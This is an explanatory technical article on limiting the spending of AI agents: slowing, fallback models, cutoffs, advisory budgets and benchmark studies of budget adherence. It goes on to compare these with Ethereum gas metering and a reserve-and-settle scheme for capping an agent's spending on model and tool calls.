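Slowing an agent down delays the work without making it cheaper. One simple method is to divide the remaining budget by the remaining time. An agent that has spent $150 of its $200 by noon then gets about $4.17 an hour until midnight. If it needs another $60 to finish, it will still fail, only later. Slowing can also raise the cost, because if a pause outlasts the provider's cache, the provider charges full price for the whole history on the next call. AWS recommends slowing for heavy but normal traffic and cutting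 off individual runaway sessions, which makes sense because an agent stuck in a loop still wastes money when slowed.

Switching to a cheaper model when the budget for one model runs out keeps the agent working. Cloudflare's gateway can do this automatically, for example by moving requests from Claude Opus 4.7 to Kimi K2.6. The fallback model needs its own limit, or total spending has no cap. Copes adds in *AI Gateway* that the new model may differ in quality, context length, tools or safety behaviour, so the operator should test it separately.

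Switching models in the middle of a task also loses the cache. Rereading a history of 100,000 tokens from the cache costs $0.02 per call on Claude Opus 5.5. A fallback model that charges $1 per million input tokens, a quarter of the price, has nothing cached, so the first call costs $0.10. If the fallback has the same discount for cached text, rereading the history then costs $0.005 per call. The switch takes six more calls to recover its cost on input alone, so it's a poor choice for an agent that is nearly finished.

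Human approval can let a worthwhile task continue past its budget, but the work stops until somebody answers, which may take until morning if the agent asks at midnight. AWS recommends requiring approval earlier, when a developer wants to add an expensive tool, upgrade the model or give the agent more capabilities. Each approval during a run also raises the cap, so it should add a fixed amount.

Stopping an agent at its cap limits spending most firmly but can lose the most work. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) simulates such a cutoff for six reasoning models. It takes answers they produced with a 256,000-token allowance and marks as wrong any that exceeded a smaller budget. Accuracy fell substantially as the budget tightened, though models that normally used less reasoning tended to lose less. The models had no chance to adapt to the smaller budgets, so the test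 measures the effect of a cutoff without warning.

A program can reduce the loss by keeping a usable answer ready. *BOSS* (2026), a method for reasoning under a hard token budget, caps the length of every model call so that the total can't exceed the budget. Between calls it can return its current answer, generate another candidate or use the rest of the budget to compare the candidates it has. This works well for questions with short answers, but a half-finished database migration has no usable answer to return.

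### Telling the agent its budget

An advisory budget gives the agent a chance to change its plans before a cutoff, but the agent may not keep to it. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that a model told to answer within 10 tokens used 157, nearly twice as many as when it was told to use 50. The paper uses the term "token elasticity" for this effect, in which a model overruns a budget that is too small and may write more than it would under a looser one. The paper's method, TALE, therefore either estimates a realistic budget for each question and puts it in the prompt, or trains the model to answer briefly without being given a number.

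Companies now offer advisory budgets for whole agent runs. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a beta feature that gives some Claude models a running countdown covering their reasoning, tool calls, tool results and output. According to the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, the feature "does not enforce a hard cap". OpenAI's Codex stops when it judges the goal complete or has used up its token budget, and the program also inserts a prompt about the budget limit, according to Willison's *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (2026).

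#### Six problems on one budget

*R3-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can divide a budget they can see. It has 50 contests each in mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. Each contest has six problems that share one budget, and the model decides how much to use on each problem. The tool-free version limits output tokens. The agentic version limits actions, such as running code, and shows the agent how many it has used and how many remain.

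Each model got either 20% or 80% of what it had used on average in contests without a budget. The researchers also ran every problem separately at several budget levels, five times per level, to measure the model's success rate p_i(ℓ) on problem i with budget ℓ. They then calculated the best possible division in hindsight, choosing a level ℓ_i for each problem, possibly zero, to

maximise p_1(ℓ_1) + … + p_6(ℓ_6), subject to ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_6 ≤ B

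The table gives the average number of programming problems solved in the agentic version.

| Model | Solved with 20% | Best division with 20% | Solved with 80% | Best division with 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.60 | 4.90 | 4.10 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.78 | 2.96 | 4.72 | 5.46 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.02 | 3.90 | 4.06 | 5.06 |
| Hy-3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 4.80 | 5.53 |
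| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.56 | 4.52 | 5.08 |

Across both versions, all subjects and both budget sizes, the best division beat the model's own result in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. Part of this gap is unavoidable because the calculation uses results that no agent has in advance. With only five runs per level, the calculation also favours levels where the model did well by chance.

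Other results are harder to explain away. In the tool-free version, all six models were less accurate on the last problem than on the first, at both budget sizes, although the order was random. With the 20% budget, the first problem alone took between 20.5% and 52.9% of the output. With the 80% budget, simply giving each problem a sixth of the tokens beat several models' own choices. (The paper's abstract puts the number at three of six, and its results section at four.)

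Wang and colleagues looked at problems that the agent missed but would have solved with the best division of the budget. When the budget was small, four of the six agents missed these problems mainly because they had used it on other problems, but when it was larger, the main reason for four of them was that they stopped after partial progress. Agents can therefore waste a visible budget by stopping too early as well as by using too much of it on some problems.

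Imposing a simple rule on the agents sometimes helped. The researchers made three of the agents try every problem once before taking a second action on any of them. DeepSeek's programming score rose from 2.60 to 4.10, and the other two agents also improved at programming. But GLM's mathematics score fell from 4.48 to 4.04. Wang and colleagues suggest that code gives useful feedback after a short try, whereas a brief attempt at a mathematics problem often doesn't show whether more work would help.

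#### Training agents to respect a budget

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can teach this skill. They trained two small Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, mainly on AppWorld, a simulated set of apps where agents complete requests by writing code. They trained a separate agent for each budgeted resource (steps, text tokens or calls to the apps), and each agent saw its total and remaining budget after every turn.

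Showing the models their budget was not enough to make them work reliably within it. With a limit of 36 steps, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model solved 37% of tasks within budget and the smaller model solved 19%. Under token budgets, the larger model finished within its limit in fewer than half of its runs.

Lamb and colleagues compared eleven training objectives, one of which rewarded success alone. They scored each by how far it fell short, on average, of the best method at the same budget. Some of the budget-based rewards show what makes the difference:

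| Objective | What the agent earns in training | Average shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | Success, minus penalties for how often and how far it overruns | 2.92 |
| Gate | 1 for success within budget, otherwise 0 | 3.33 |
| Gate-Neg | Like Gate, but −1 for any overrun | 6.00 |
| Trunc | 1 for success before a forced stop at the limit, otherwise 0 | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | Success, minus a penalty that grows with the overrun | 14.01 |

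Trunc, which ends every training run at the limit, did worse than Gate, which lets the run continue. Neither method rewards success after the limit, but under Gate, training can still use what the agent did there. Cutting every run short therefore seems to be a poor way to prepare an agent for a cutoff.

Gate-Neg generally kept agents within budget most often, but they completed somewhat fewer tasks. To see why, suppose an agent near its limit can either stop for a reward of zero or make one more attempt, which succeeds within budget with probability p and overruns with probability q. Under Gate, the attempt has an expected reward of p, so the agent should always try again, however small the chance of success. Under Gate-Neg, the expected reward is p − q, so the agent should try again only if success is more likely than an overrun. An operator who pays for every overrun may prefer the Gate-Neg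 agent.

Three of the budget-trained versions also made more app calls per step when the step limit was tighter, about 1.9 under a limit of 10 steps compared with 1.5 to 1.6 under a limit of 32. Agents trained on success alone made about one call per step. The prompt had advised all the agents to combine calls, so combining more of them under a tight limit was sensible, but it means a limit on steps can leave the number of calls almost unchanged.

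The benefits carried over to budgets the agents hadn't trained on and to a separate benchmark of personal-assistant tasks. But the study covers one family of small models in simulated settings, and most comparisons are based on one training run each. No method kept every run within budget, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that "a strict deployment budget therefore still requires a cutoff."

### Should the agent see what is left?

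The best argument for showing agents their remaining budget is that it changes how they plan. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) added a budget display to web-search agents and reports better results with fewer resources. In its case studies with Gemini 2.5 Pro, an agent without the display ran direct searches until its budget ran out, while an agent with the display changed strategy according to how much was left. *BudgetThinker* (2025) trained models with repeated reminders of the remaining budget as they reasoned. The trained models stayed within their limits and used most of the budget, while the original model followed limits poorly.

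These results don't show how much a budget display helps on its own, because BudgetThinker combined reminders with training, and Lamb and colleagues never tested their trained agents without the countdown. Their success-only agents also saw the countdown but spent about the same amount whatever budget it showed. A display probably helps most when training has attached consequences to it, or when the model is capable enough to plan around it without that training.

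Displaying the remaining budget may not be enough, because the agent also has to know what the rest of the task will cost. An agent that sees $2 left will carry on if it wrongly believes it needs only $1. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded runs by five models in four environments, then replayed each run and asked the model at every turn to estimate a range for the remaining cost or declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the estimates were too low more often than too high. On SWE-bench, a set of software problems, the estimated range contained the true cost in 6.5% to 44.3% of cases. In failed runs, models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

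The predictions can still be useful to software outside the agent. When Lin and colleagues stopped runs as soon as the model classified the task as impossible, they saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, while the success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The study used recorded runs, so the savings don't account for the tokens needed to request an estimate at every turn.

A visible budget can also make an agent too cautious. BudgetThinker reports that models trained with a rival method, ThinkPrune, often stopped before using their allowance, which can hurt their performance on hard problems. An agent may instead treat the budget as a target. Lamb and colleagues' budget-trained agents generally used more steps and tokens when the stated allowance was larger. An operator who tells an agent it has $50 for a $5 task may therefore pay more than one who tells it $8.

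On balance, showing the agent its budget looks worthwhile, as long as the stated amount is realistic and the gateway enforces its own limit. The countdown should go at the end of the prompt, because putting it at the beginning would change the opening text every round and invalidate the cache.

### Saving and reporting after the budget runs out

If a cutoff blocks every action, the operator may pay for the work and receive nothing. Findings that exist only in the agent's history are lost, and whoever continues the task has to pay for them again. That person also needs to know which files the agent changed, because it may have stopped partway through a set.

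When a goal reaches its budget, Codex sends the agent a final prompt. According to Shi's blog post on the program's source code, the prompt instructs the agent to start no substantial new work and to summarise what it tried, what it found, what blocked it and what should happen next. The program also records that the goal stopped at its budget instead of marking it complete, which matters for any other software that acts on finished work.

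R3-Bench also lets an agent submit answers after it has used all its counted actions, though further counted actions are blocked. In the tool-free version, most models get a second call whose tokens don't count toward the budget. This call runs with reasoning switched off and without the original problems, and is used only to copy out answers from the earlier work. Wang and colleagues checked 300 of these calls by hand and found none in which the model had solved a problem again.

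These restrictions matter because an agent allowed unlimited "reporting" could continue its analysis inside the report. A gateway can prevent this by allowing one final model call with a fixed maximum length and only the tools that save files or send a report to the operator. Money for this final step has to be reserved, like the dollar held back under the wind-down rule, so ordinary work has to stop at B − f, where B is the budget and f is the most the step can cost.

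The amount f depends on the length of the history. If the cache has expired, the input alone for the final call to Claude Opus 5.5 can cost $0.40 with 100,000 tokens of history, compared with $0.04 with 10,000. A reserve that was large enough early in a run may therefore be too small at the end. The final call also needs its own allowance under any rate limit, or the gateway may reject it for coming too soon.

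An agent may not finish properly even when finishing uses none of its budget. Under the tighter budget in R3-Bench, badly formatted or incomplete submissions were the largest cause of DeepSeek's missed problems, at 27%. Software can save the agent's files and history after every step without relying on the agent to remember.

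## How gas metering works in blockchain virtual machines

Since 2015, the blockchain network Ethereum has put a hard spending limit on every program it runs. A blockchain is a record that many independent computers, called nodes, each keep a copy of. Ethereum's record includes programs, called smart contracts, that can hold and transfer money. Anyone can add or run one by sending a signed request called a transaction. Each node runs these programs on a virtual machine, software that executes programs one instruction at a time. The machine charges for every instruction in a unit called gas and stops the program when its gas runs out.

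### Why the network needs a meter

Nodes can't screen out every program that would run forever, because no general procedure can identify them all. Suppose a procedure H could always tell whether a program halts. Somebody could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of the result, looping forever if H returns "halts" and stopping if H returns "runs forever". H is wrong about D either way, so H can't exist. Developers can still work out a maximum cost for many programs before running them, but not for every program. ethos.dev's *Ethereum Gas, Fuel & Fees* gives this as the reason the sender has to state a maximum in advance.

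Even a program that halts can use too much computation. Every node that checks a transaction reruns the program, so one second of needless work takes up a second on thousands of machines.

The gas count depends only on which instructions a program executes, so all nodes stop it at the same point. Under a time limit, a fast node might finish the program and record its result while a slow one cut it off, and their copies of the record would no longer match.

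Gas also guarantees that every program halts. Let g_i be the gas left after i instructions and c_i the cost of the next one:

g_(i+1) = g_i − c_i

Every instruction that lets a program continue uses at least one unit of gas, so a program with G units executes at most G instructions. The few instructions that use no gas, such as STOP, end the call that contains them, so a program can't loop on them.

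### One transaction from start to finish

The sender of a transaction sets a gas limit and the most they will pay per unit of gas, usually in gwei. One gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency. With a limit of 100,000 gas and a maximum price of 20 gwei, the fee is at most

100,000 × 20 × 10⁻⁹ = 0.002 ether

Before the program starts, the node checks that the sender can pay the maximum gas fee and sets that money aside. The sender also needs enough ether to cover any amount the transaction transfers to someone else.

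The machine first charges a fixed 21,000 gas, plus an amount for any data attached to the transaction, and then charges for each instruction. *Broken Metre* (Perez and Livshits, 2020) gives the example of a small program that multiplies 2 by 3 and stores the result. The table applies the paper's prices to the 100,000-gas limit. The stack is the machine's list of working values.

| Step | Gas charged | Gas left |
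|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge | 21,000 | 79,000 |
| Put 2 on the stack | 3 | 78,997 |
| Put 3 on the stack | 3 | 78,994 |
| Multiply | 5 | 78,989 |
| Put the storage location on the stack | 3 | 78,986 |
| Write the result to new storage | 20,000 | 58,986 |

The transaction uses 41,014 gas. At 20 gwei, the sender pays about 0.00082 ether and gets a refund for the 58,986 unused units. Storage accounts for most of the fee because nodes have to keep the stored value indefinitely, while the multiplication takes only about a tenth of a microsecond. A 2021 upgrade made this write slightly more expensive by adding 2,100 gas for the first use of a storage location in a transaction.

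Suppose the sender had set the limit at 41,000. After the fixed charge and the first four instructions, 19,986 gas remain, but the write needs 20,000. The machine doesn't run the write and reverses everything the program has done, including any transfers of money. The sender still pays for all 41,000 units. Without this charge, an attacker could make the nodes work for nothing by always setting the limit slightly too low. A program that detects a problem itself can stop with the REVERT instruction, which also undoes its effects but returns the unused gas.

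The machine also gives credit for clearing storage that a program no longer needs. Some users exploited this by filling storage with junk when gas was cheap and clearing it for credit when gas was expensive. Since 2021, the credit can't exceed a fifth of the gas that the transaction used.

### Calls inside calls

Smart contracts often call one another, and the calling program decides how much of its gas to hand over. The current rule dates from 2016, when Buterin (2016), in *EIP-150*, proposed that a caller always keep a small part. EIPs, or Ethereum Improvement Proposals, are the numbered documents in which developers propose changes to the network. If the caller has N gas left after paying for the call itself, it can pass on at most

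N − ⌊N/64⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. A caller with 100,000 gas can therefore pass on 98,438 and keeps 1,562. If the called program runs out, the machine reverses only that program's effects and the caller continues with what it kept.

The 1,562 units are enough for the caller to detect the failure and stop, but not to record it in new storage. A caller that needs to do more must pass on less than the maximum, just as an operator must hold back money for an agent's final report.

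The rule also limits how deeply calls can nest. If each call costs p and every caller passes on as much as it can, the innermost of d nested calls has

g_d = (63/64)^d · (G + 63p) − 63p

gas left from a starting amount of G. With the 5.5 million gas and the call price of 700 in Buterin's proposal, this reaches zero after about 307 calls. Buterin's own estimate was about 340. At today's maximum for a transaction and the current price of 100 gas for a call to a contract already in use, the figure is about 500.

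Before 2016, the only limit on how deeply calls could nest was a fixed one of about 1,000. An attacker could nest calls almost to that limit and then call a victim's contract. The victim's next call would fail however much gas it had, and a contract that didn't check for the failure could, for example, record a payment it had never made. Under the 63/64 rule, nested calls run out of gas long before they reach the fixed limit.

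Another reason for the change was compatibility with existing contracts. Many passed on all but 40 of their remaining gas when making a call, because a call cost 40. Once a call cost 700, those calls would have requested more gas than was available and failed. The new rule passes on the maximum allowed instead.

### Limits on a call, a transaction and a block

Nodes process transactions in batches called blocks, one every 12 seconds. Validators, the nodes that take turns adding blocks, set a gas limit for each block, so gas has limits at three levels.

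| Limit | Who sets it | Largest size | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | The calling program | 63/64 of its remaining gas | The machine reverses the call, and the caller continues |
| Transaction | The sender | 16,777,216 gas | The machine reverses the transaction, and the sender pays for the full limit |
| Block | The validators | About 60 million gas | Other transactions wait for a later block |

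The block figure comes from *Glamsterdam Gives Ethereum a Second Gas Meter*, a post on Reactive Network's company blog. The figure amounts to a rate limit of about 5 million gas per second, shared by all users.

Until December 2025, a single Ethereum transaction could use all the gas in a block. Ethereum then capped each transaction at 16,777,216 gas (2²⁴), as proposed in *EIP-7825* (Rebuffo and Wahrstätter, 2024), because a very large transaction can take a long time to check and spreads work unevenly between blocks. *EIP-7825 Empirical Report*, an analysis on the proposals' website, covered 244.6 million transactions over 183 days and found that 0.04% had a gas limit above the cap. Another analysis, *Capping Transaction Gas*, put the cost to the worst-affected user at under 0.27 ether over six months.

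The cap applies per transaction rather than per user. A user whose work needs 60 million gas can split it into four transactions if the steps allow it. The three additional fixed charges add 63,000 gas, or about 0.1%. The cap makes each piece of work easier to check but barely limits how much one user can do.

### A price that responds to demand

The rules above fix the number of gas units, but the price of a unit in ether changes. Senders used to bid for space in each block. Perez and Livshits found a median bid of 9.1 gwei in late 2019 and early 2020, about nine times the minimum needed for a transaction to be accepted.

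EIP-1559 replaced most of this auction in August 2021 with a base fee that the network calculates. Let b be the base fee in the current block, u the gas that the block used, and T a target equal to half the block limit. The next block's base fee is

b_next = b × (1 + (u − T)/(8T))

With a gas limit of 60 million, the target is 30 million. If the base fee is 20 gwei, a full block raises it to 22.5, a block with 45 million gas raises it to 21.25, and an empty one lowers it to 17.5. Ten full blocks in a row, which take two minutes, raise it from 20 to about 65 gwei. Someone can therefore fill blocks with transactions for a while, but the base fee rises by an eighth every 12 seconds as long as they continue.

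The maximum price senders set protects them from fee increases. If the base fee is 12 gwei and the sender adds a 1 gwei tip for the validator, the 41,014-gas transaction costs about 0.00053 ether. If the base fee rises above the sender's maximum of 20 gwei, the transaction waits.

The network destroys the base fee instead of paying it to the validator, so a validator can't fill blocks with its own transactions for free. Perez and Livshits had pointed out that under the older auction, a miner (then the equivalent of a validator) could include deliberately slow programs at a gas price of zero.

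### When prices do not match costs

A gas limit protects nodes only if each instruction's price reflects the work it causes. In September 2016, attackers exploited an underpriced instruction, EXTCODESIZE, which looks up the size of another contract's code. The lookup can require a slow disk search, but it cost only 20 gas. According to Perez and Livshits, about 1,500 of these lookups cost less than a cent. When they replayed the attack on their own machine, the malicious transactions took 20 to 80 seconds each, compared with a few milliseconds for an average transaction. During the attack, the network produced blocks at less than half its normal rate.

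Soon afterward, a second attack used an instruction then called SUICIDE, which deleted a contract and sent its remaining ether to any address, creating an account there if none existed. The instruction required no gas, so attackers created accounts in bulk for almost nothing and filled the nodes' memory.

EIP-150 raised the price of deletion from 0 to 5,000 gas, with another 25,000 if it created an account. It also raised the prices of instructions that read from disk. Buterin calculated the new prices so that checking a full block would require reading about 8 megabytes of data. Later upgrades raised them again.

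| Instruction | Before October 2016 | After EIP-150 | Since 2021, on first use in a transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the size of a contract's code | 20 | 700 | 2,600 |
| Look up an account's balance | 20 | 400 | 2,600 |
| Read a stored value | 50 | 200 | 2,100 |
| Call another contract | 40 | 700 | 2,600 |

#### Searching for the slowest program

Perez and Livshits tested whether the gas charged for each instruction after 2016 was right. They modified Ethereum node software to time each instruction, then replayed two and a half months of real transactions from 2018.

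Even simple arithmetic was mispriced. Multiplication and division each cost 5 gas, but division took almost five times as long (476 nanoseconds compared with 97). Raising a number to a power cost on average ten times as much gas as division but took 40% less time. Disk access was priced even less accurately, because its speed depends on whether the data is already in memory. Most large test programs ran between 27 and 29 times faster with the operating system's disk cache than without it, but the gas charge was the same.

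In a separate sample of blocks from after EIP-150, the gas that transactions used had a correlation of 0.91 with new storage and 0.51 with processor time. The paper describes processor time as "completely uncorrelated" with gas, although 0.51 is a moderate correlation. Still, the gap between the two figures suggested that a program that avoided new storage could use little gas and take a long time to run.

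They then searched for the slowest programs they could find. For a program p that uses g(p) gas and runs for t(p) seconds, they minimised the gas it consumed per second:

f(p) = g(p)/t(p)

With about 100 instructions to choose from, there are too many possible programs to test them all. The search therefore used a genetic algorithm, which produces better candidates from earlier ones. It began with random programs, choosing slow instructions more often, and ran them to measure f. It then joined parts of different programs and swapped individual instructions at random. To keep the joined programs valid, it cut two programs only at points where they had the same number of values on the stack. The programs had about 4,000 instructions each and no loops.

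An average transaction on the test machine consumed about 20 million gas per second. The first generation of programs consumed 1.25 million per second, and generation 243 consumed 107,000. A nearly full block of these programs took about 93 seconds to check, at a time when a new block arrived every 13 seconds.

Perez and Livshits (2019) gave the headline slowdown as 50 times in an early version of their paper. The published version gives 100 times in its abstract and more than 180 times in its results. The last figure follows from the measured speeds, since 20 million divided by 107,000 is about 187.

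The attack also worked on software the algorithm hadn't been tuned against. Geth, the most widely used program for running a node, took about 76 seconds to run 10 million gas of malicious transactions, and Parity, a competing program, took 47 seconds. On a faster machine, Parity still took 18 seconds. Perez and Livshits estimated that, for about $0.74 a block, an attacker could make nodes on ordinary hardware fall behind. They tested this on a private network and concede that nobody knew how many real nodes ran on such hardware.

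Geth's developers fixed the problem by making disk access faster, which cut the time to 3.3 seconds. In 2021, *EIP-2929*, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal that quoted the measurements from *Broken Metre*, also roughly tripled the prices of instructions that read stored data.

These results show what a block limit has to be based on. If f_min is the lowest gas consumption per second that any program can reach, checking a block of L gas takes up to L/f_min seconds. To keep the check under t seconds, validators need

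L ≤ t · f_min

This bound uses the speed of the slowest program rather than the average one, because an attacker will choose the slowest. Validators can therefore raise the limit safely only after better software or prices have raised f_min.

#### Prices that adapt

Developers could also let prices change automatically. *An Adaptive Gas Cost Mechanism for Ethereum* (2017) measured each instruction separately by running the code behind it in an emulated environment. According to Perez and Livshits, its pricing scheme charges extra when a contract uses one instruction far more often than usual. This would have made the EXTCODESIZE attack expensive and barely affected ordinary programs. But Perez and Livshits doubt that it would stop an attacker who knows about it, and their own slow programs mixed several kinds of disk access.

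### The 2026 repricing

Ethereum is now preparing another large round of price changes, in an upgrade called Glamsterdam. Prices for stored data last changed in 2021, and the amount of data has grown considerably since. The Ethereum Foundation's slides *Glamsterdam repricings* (June 2026) described some instructions as overpriced, which wastes capacity, and others as underpriced, which makes it unsafe to raise the block limit.

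The proposed EIP-8038 would raise the gas charge for accessing stored data. Another proposal, EIP-8037, would raise the charge for adding new data and meter that gas separately from the gas used for ordinary execution. CryptoPotato's *Ethereum's Much-Awaited Glamsterdam Upgrade Finally Gets a December Test Date* reports that the storage charge for creating a contract will rise from 32,000 to 183,600 gas.

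The separate meter addresses a weakness of having only one unit. If validators raise a single limit to allow more computation, they also allow more permanent storage. *EVM Workloads in the Wild* (Heimbach and Babel, 2026) found that the mix of work varies too much for one set of relative prices. In 2025, writing to storage accounted for 34.9% of execution gas on Ethereum. On Base, which runs the same kind of programs, the large items were storage reads (29.2%) and computation (24.3%). Ethereum's mix moved towards computation as its block limit doubled during the year.

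Changing gas prices can break existing programs. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) replayed past transactions under the new prices. Most had the same outcome. Some ran out of gas but succeeded with a higher limit. A few failed even with a much higher limit, typically because a contract had a gas amount written into its code or decided what to do by checking how much gas was left. Buterin had to work around the first problem in 2016, when contracts assumed that a call would always cost 40 gas. The second can arise when a program is shown its remaining budget, because a price change can then change the program's behaviour.

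Developers cancelled a test planned for 26 October 2026 after the security firm ChainSecurity warned about the effect on existing contracts. CryptoPotato cites one developer's estimate that 15,000 contracts could be affected. The developers still kept the proposal, and *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that both changes will go to the Hoodi test network unaltered. CryptoPotato expects the upgrade to reach the main network in late January or early February 2027, but developers have not set a date, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

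If the new prices work as intended, validators could raise the block limit considerably. Beiko (2026) reports in *Soldøgn Interop Recap* that developers agreed on a floor of 200 million gas after the upgrade. Validators still have to choose that limit themselves. Investing News Network's *Glamsterdam's Impact on Ethereum* (2026) reported in October that there was no decision yet for the main network.

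Gas prices can also become wrong because the machines change. Buterin (2024), in *EIP-7667*, notes that developers priced hash functions, which turn data into short fingerprints, by how long an ordinary processor takes to run them. Some networks now use specialised systems to prove mathematically that a block is correct, and hash functions require a lot of computation on those systems. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) concludes that developers should treat gas prices as measurements to update, not as constants.

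### Fuel in WebAssembly and compute units in Solana

WebAssembly is a program format that browsers and servers use to run untrusted code. Wasmtime, a popular runtime that executes WebAssembly on servers, can give each program a supply of "fuel". Most instructions use one unit, however long they take. When the fuel runs out, Wasmtime either stops the program or pauses it so that the software that started it can add more.

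Fuel has no price in money, and running out doesn't undo anything. If the program has already written a file through the host, the file stays. The fuel count also leaves out the work the host does for the program, unless the host's developer subtracts fuel for it. A program could therefore use little fuel and still keep the host busy, much as the 2016 attackers kept Ethereum's disks busy with cheap instructions.

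Counting instructions slows a program down somewhat, so Wasmtime also offers a faster method in which the program regularly checks whether its time is up. The program's stopping point then depends on the speed of the machine. That is acceptable on a single server, but on a blockchain the nodes would get different results.

Solana, another blockchain, measures work in compute units and allows up to 1.4 million per transaction. Like Ethereum, it reverses the effects of a failed transaction but still charges the sender the fee. But a called program draws on the same supply of units as its caller, and none are held back for the caller. This is simpler than the 63/64 rule, but the caller can't recover if the called program fails, because the whole transaction fails too.

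Solana also handles unused units differently. Senders can pay a priority fee to have a transaction processed sooner, and the network calculates it from the units they request, not the units they use. Someone who requests 1.4 million units and uses 100,000 pays 14 times the priority fee of someone who requests 100,000 at the same price per unit. On Ethereum, setting a high limit costs nothing extra if the program succeeds, so senders have less reason to estimate accurately.

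### What makes gas work

Gas can enforce an exact limit because the rules for charging it are fixed for the length of a run. The gateway in the three-rule example had to check that spending so far plus the most a call could cost stayed within the budget. Ethereum's virtual machine makes the same check before every instruction, but uses the exact gas charge instead of a maximum. The charge may depend on the instruction's inputs, such as how much memory it needs, but the machine can calculate it before running the instruction.

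The steps also have to be deterministic, so that the same program with the same inputs and stored data uses the same gas on every node. Anyone can then check a gas charge by running the transaction again. Wallet software estimates gas by simulating a transaction before sending it. The estimate can be wrong if another transaction changes the stored data before the sent one runs, so senders usually add a margin.

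A blockchain virtual machine can safely stop a program at any instruction because it can undo the program's changes. If a transfer runs out of gas halfway, the machine reverses it, so money doesn't leave one account without reaching the other. This works because a smart contract can change only the shared record and can't send an email or call a website. An AI agent's tools can do both, and stopping the agent doesn't undo an email it has already sent.

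The virtual machine that executes a contract also meters its gas. A contract can read how much gas it has left, but it can't add more or execute an instruction without using gas. Ethereum therefore has complete mediation within a transaction, meaning that every instruction is checked against the remaining gas, without a separate gateway. An AI agent's model calls usually run on a provider's computers, where the operator's gateway can't count the work step by step.

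## Charging for actions whose cost is unknown in advance

An AI agent's model and tool calls rarely meet the four conditions that let Ethereum enforce an exact gas limit.

| Condition | Model call | Tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Exact price beforehand | Only for the input, because the output has no fixed length | Yes for a flat fee, no for a job of unknown length |
| Same inputs, same cost | No, because one prompt can produce answers of different lengths | Sometimes |
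| Reversible | No, the provider charges for whatever the model has written | No for a sent email; a payment comes back only if the recipient or the bank returns it |
| Metering by the enforcer | No, the provider counts the tokens | Rarely, because vendors usually count their own charges |

Khan treats not knowing the price in advance as the main difference. The price of a model call depends on the provider's price list and its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, so the operator learns the price only after the call.

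A call's exact cost is known only after it finishes, so a gateway that checks only past spending detects an overrun after the call that caused it. The gateway can instead reserve the most a call can cost and release the unused part afterward, as Ethereum does with a transaction's maximum fee. It limits the cost with an output cap, which plays the role of Ethereum's gas limit. The cap is a setting in the request that makes the provider stop generating after a given number of tokens. If a call reaches its cap, the answer breaks off partway, and the operator still pays for it.

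### Reservation and settlement

Hotels use this method when they block a deposit on a guest's card and later charge the actual bill. The gateway keeps two running totals: S, the charges it has settled, and R, the money it has set aside for calls that are still running. Let T be an upper estimate of the call's input tokens, q the output cap, and p_in and p_out the prices per token. Each call goes through five steps:

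1. The gateway calculates the most the call can cost, m = p_in·T + p_out·q.
2. It checks whether S + R + m ≤ B, where B is the budget. If so, it reserves the money by adding m to R. If not, it refuses the call.
3. It sends the call with the output cap set to q.
4. It reads the token counts that the provider reports and works out the actual cost c.
5. It settles the call by subtracting m from R and adding c to S, which releases m − c.

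Take a call with 20,000 input tokens and an output cap of 8,000, at illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The gateway reserves

20,000 × $3/1,000,000 + 8,000 × $15/1,000,000 = $0.06 + $0.12 = $0.18

If the model writes only 1,000 tokens, the call costs $0.06 + $0.015 = $0.075, and the gateway releases $0.105.

If every call looked like this one, a $5 budget would cover 65 calls with the release. Without it, the gateway would refuse the 28th call, after actual spending of about $2.03.

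The same steps can apply to tools. For a purchase at a fixed price, the gateway reserves exactly that price. A tool with no upper limit on its charge, such as a database query priced by the amount of data it reads, needs its own cap before the gateway can reserve anything for it.

### The guarantee and its premises

Real spending never exceeds B if no call costs more than its reservation. A reservation goes ahead only if it keeps S + R at or below B. Settling a call changes S + R by c − m, which is never positive under this condition, so S + R stays at or below B throughout. The calls still running can cost at most R in total, so real spending can't exceed S + R.

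The argument needs four premises:

- The estimate of the input and its price is never too low.
- The provider honours the output cap.
- The provider reports usage truthfully.
- The check and the reservation in step 2 are atomic, meaning that no other call can read or change the totals between them.

Khan proves a version of this result, but the published proof adds up all the reservations and concludes that their sum can't exceed the budget. That holds only if the gateway never releases reserved money. The 65 calls above reserve a total of $11.70 under a $5 budget, although they cost only about $4.88. Counting settled charges plus open reservations, as in the argument above, avoids the problem.

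Truthful reporting matters only because the operator releases the unused part of each reservation. Khan points out that an operator who charges every reservation in full doesn't need to trust the provider's usage figures, but in the example that would mean giving up 38 of the 65 calls.

### How the premises fail

The input estimate can be too low even though the gateway has the whole prompt. Khan's budget library, written in Rust, estimates tokens from the size of the request in bytes. This tends to overestimate, because a token usually covers several bytes of English text. But providers can add text after the request arrives, for example by expanding tool descriptions. In Khan's tests of Anthropic's models, the worst request had nested tool descriptions and used 1.88 times the library's estimate before any safety margin. The library doubles its estimate for Anthropic, which covered this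 request with about 6% to spare. If Anthropic adopted a tokenizer that split the same text into 7% more tokens, the request would exceed the doubled estimate.

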